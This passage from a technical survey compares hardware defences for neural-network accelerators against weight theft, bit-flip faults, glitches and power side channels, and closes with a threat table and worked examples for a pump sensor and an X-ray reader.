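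RADAR's checksums have only two or three bits, so some damaged groups of weights will still match. When a checksum doesn't match, RADAR sets the whole group to zero. *Crossfire* (2025) points out that this restores only part of the accuracy and also removes undamaged weights, which does further harm when many bits are flipped.

*DeepNcode* (2024) compares RADAR with HASHTAG, which stores hashes of selected layers. HASHTAG detected all attacks on a ResNet-18 with 0.01% more computation and 1.8 KB of memory, but it would miss bit flips in the other layers. *DeepNcode* also mentions DNN-Defender, which swaps data inside the DRAM and, like shuffling, only reduces a targeted attack to the level of a random one.

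Parity needs no extra memory because it uses the last bit of each weight as the check. Suppose this bit is 1 when the other seven contain an odd number of ones. The weight 00000101 then passes, since its first seven bits contain a single one. If an attacker flips the top bit, those seven bits contain two ones and the check fails. But if the attacker also flips the last bit, the weight becomes 10000100, or −124, and passes. Parity also sacrifices more precision in four-bit weights, where the check takes up a quarter of the bits.

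Maji and colleagues encrypt the weights together with their parity bits, which Lee and colleagues say makes a successful forgery less likely. How much less likely depends on the form of encryption. With the pad described above, the same two flips would still pass the parity check. With a cipher that scrambles a whole 16-byte block after any change, each of the 16 decrypted weights has an even chance of passing, so the whole block passes about once in 2^16, or 65,536, attempts. This protects well against random flips, but is far weaker than a 56-bit MAC against an attacker who can keep trying.

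*SANAI* (2026) repairs damaged weights, so the device keeps running where a failed MAC check would stop it. It embeds keyed parity bits in the weights and spreads them out so that concentrated bit flips don't overwhelm the correction. Networks stayed close to their original accuracy with up to 12% of bits wrong, and the checking circuit added 0.41% to the area.

### Glitches and side channels

A check on stored data can't detect a mistake the chip makes while multiplying, so Maji and colleagues put a small cipher circuit on the chip as a fault sensor. It repeatedly encrypts and decrypts a number, which should return to its original value after a fixed number of cycles. Because ciphers are very sensitive to errors, a glitch that disturbs the whole chip almost certainly changes the result, and the chip can then stop.

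The sensor added 5.9% to the area and detected all 3 million clock glitches and all 100,000 electromagnetic glitches in the tests. It misses faults aimed precisely enough to hit the multipliers without affecting the sensor. Recomputing suspicious results, as Ordoñez and Yang do for the last layer, can catch some of these faults.

Protecting against power measurements adds much more overhead. The usual method splits each number into random parts. For example, 5 can become 12 and 9, because their sum, 21, leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 16. The chip computes with the parts separately, so its power consumption at any moment depends on random numbers. Lee and colleagues report that one version of this method increased an accelerator's energy use by a factor of 37.9. A design that allowed only powers of two as weights reduced this factor to 5.5, with 64% more area.

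### Matching measures to threats

The table assumes that authenticated encryption covers weights, inputs and activations, and that the device has a version record to stop replays.

| Threat | Shuffled weights | Authenticated encryption | Keyed checksum or parity | Fault sensor | Splitting values into random parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights from memory | Partial protection | Protects | No | No | No |
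| Copying inputs or activations from memory | No | Protects | No | No | No |
| Flipping bits in memory | Hides targets at best | Detects | Detects most, may correct | No | No |
| Putting old data back | No | Detects | No | No | No |
| Clock or electromagnetic glitches | No | Only if they corrupt data being loaded | Only if they corrupt weights being loaded | Detects widespread ones | No |
| Measuring power or radiation | No, if the order is fixed | No | No | No | Protects, at high cost |

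Suppose a cheap sensor listens to a factory pump and warns of wear. Its inputs aren't private, and its maker mainly wants to stop competitors from copying the network. If the network has 1 MB of weights and runs ten times a second, the sensor must read 10 MB of weights per second. One of the small engines in Hua and colleagues' TPU estimate handles 124 MB/s, takes up 0.0031 square millimetres and uses 3.85 milliwatts. It could encrypt the weights and calculate MACs while staying idle most of the time, so there is little reason to choose shuffling for a new chip.

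Shuffling makes sense for this sensor if the maker must use an existing chip that either computes in memory or can reorder weights internally but has no encryption engine. The maker should then train the network from scratch, keep earlier versions secret, and keep the activations on the chip. A keyed checksum would catch most damaged weights. If a false reading could cause nothing worse than an unnecessary inspection, the maker could leave out the fault sensor.

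A portable device that reads X-rays needs much more protection, because the images are private and a wrong answer can injure someone. Authenticated encryption should cover the weights, images and activations, with the version counters kept on the chip. If the device has 100 MB of weights and processes ten images a second, it reads 1 GB/s of weights. Even if activations double that traffic, a single 16 GB/s encryption engine is busy only an eighth of the time.

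The X-ray device also needs a fault sensor and a second computation of suspicious scores. If a check fails, the device should show an error instead of a diagnosis, and the hospital needs another way to read X-rays while the device is out of service. Splitting values into random parts as well makes sense if an attacker could measure the device while it runs. Shuffling the weights would add little, since encryption already hides them.
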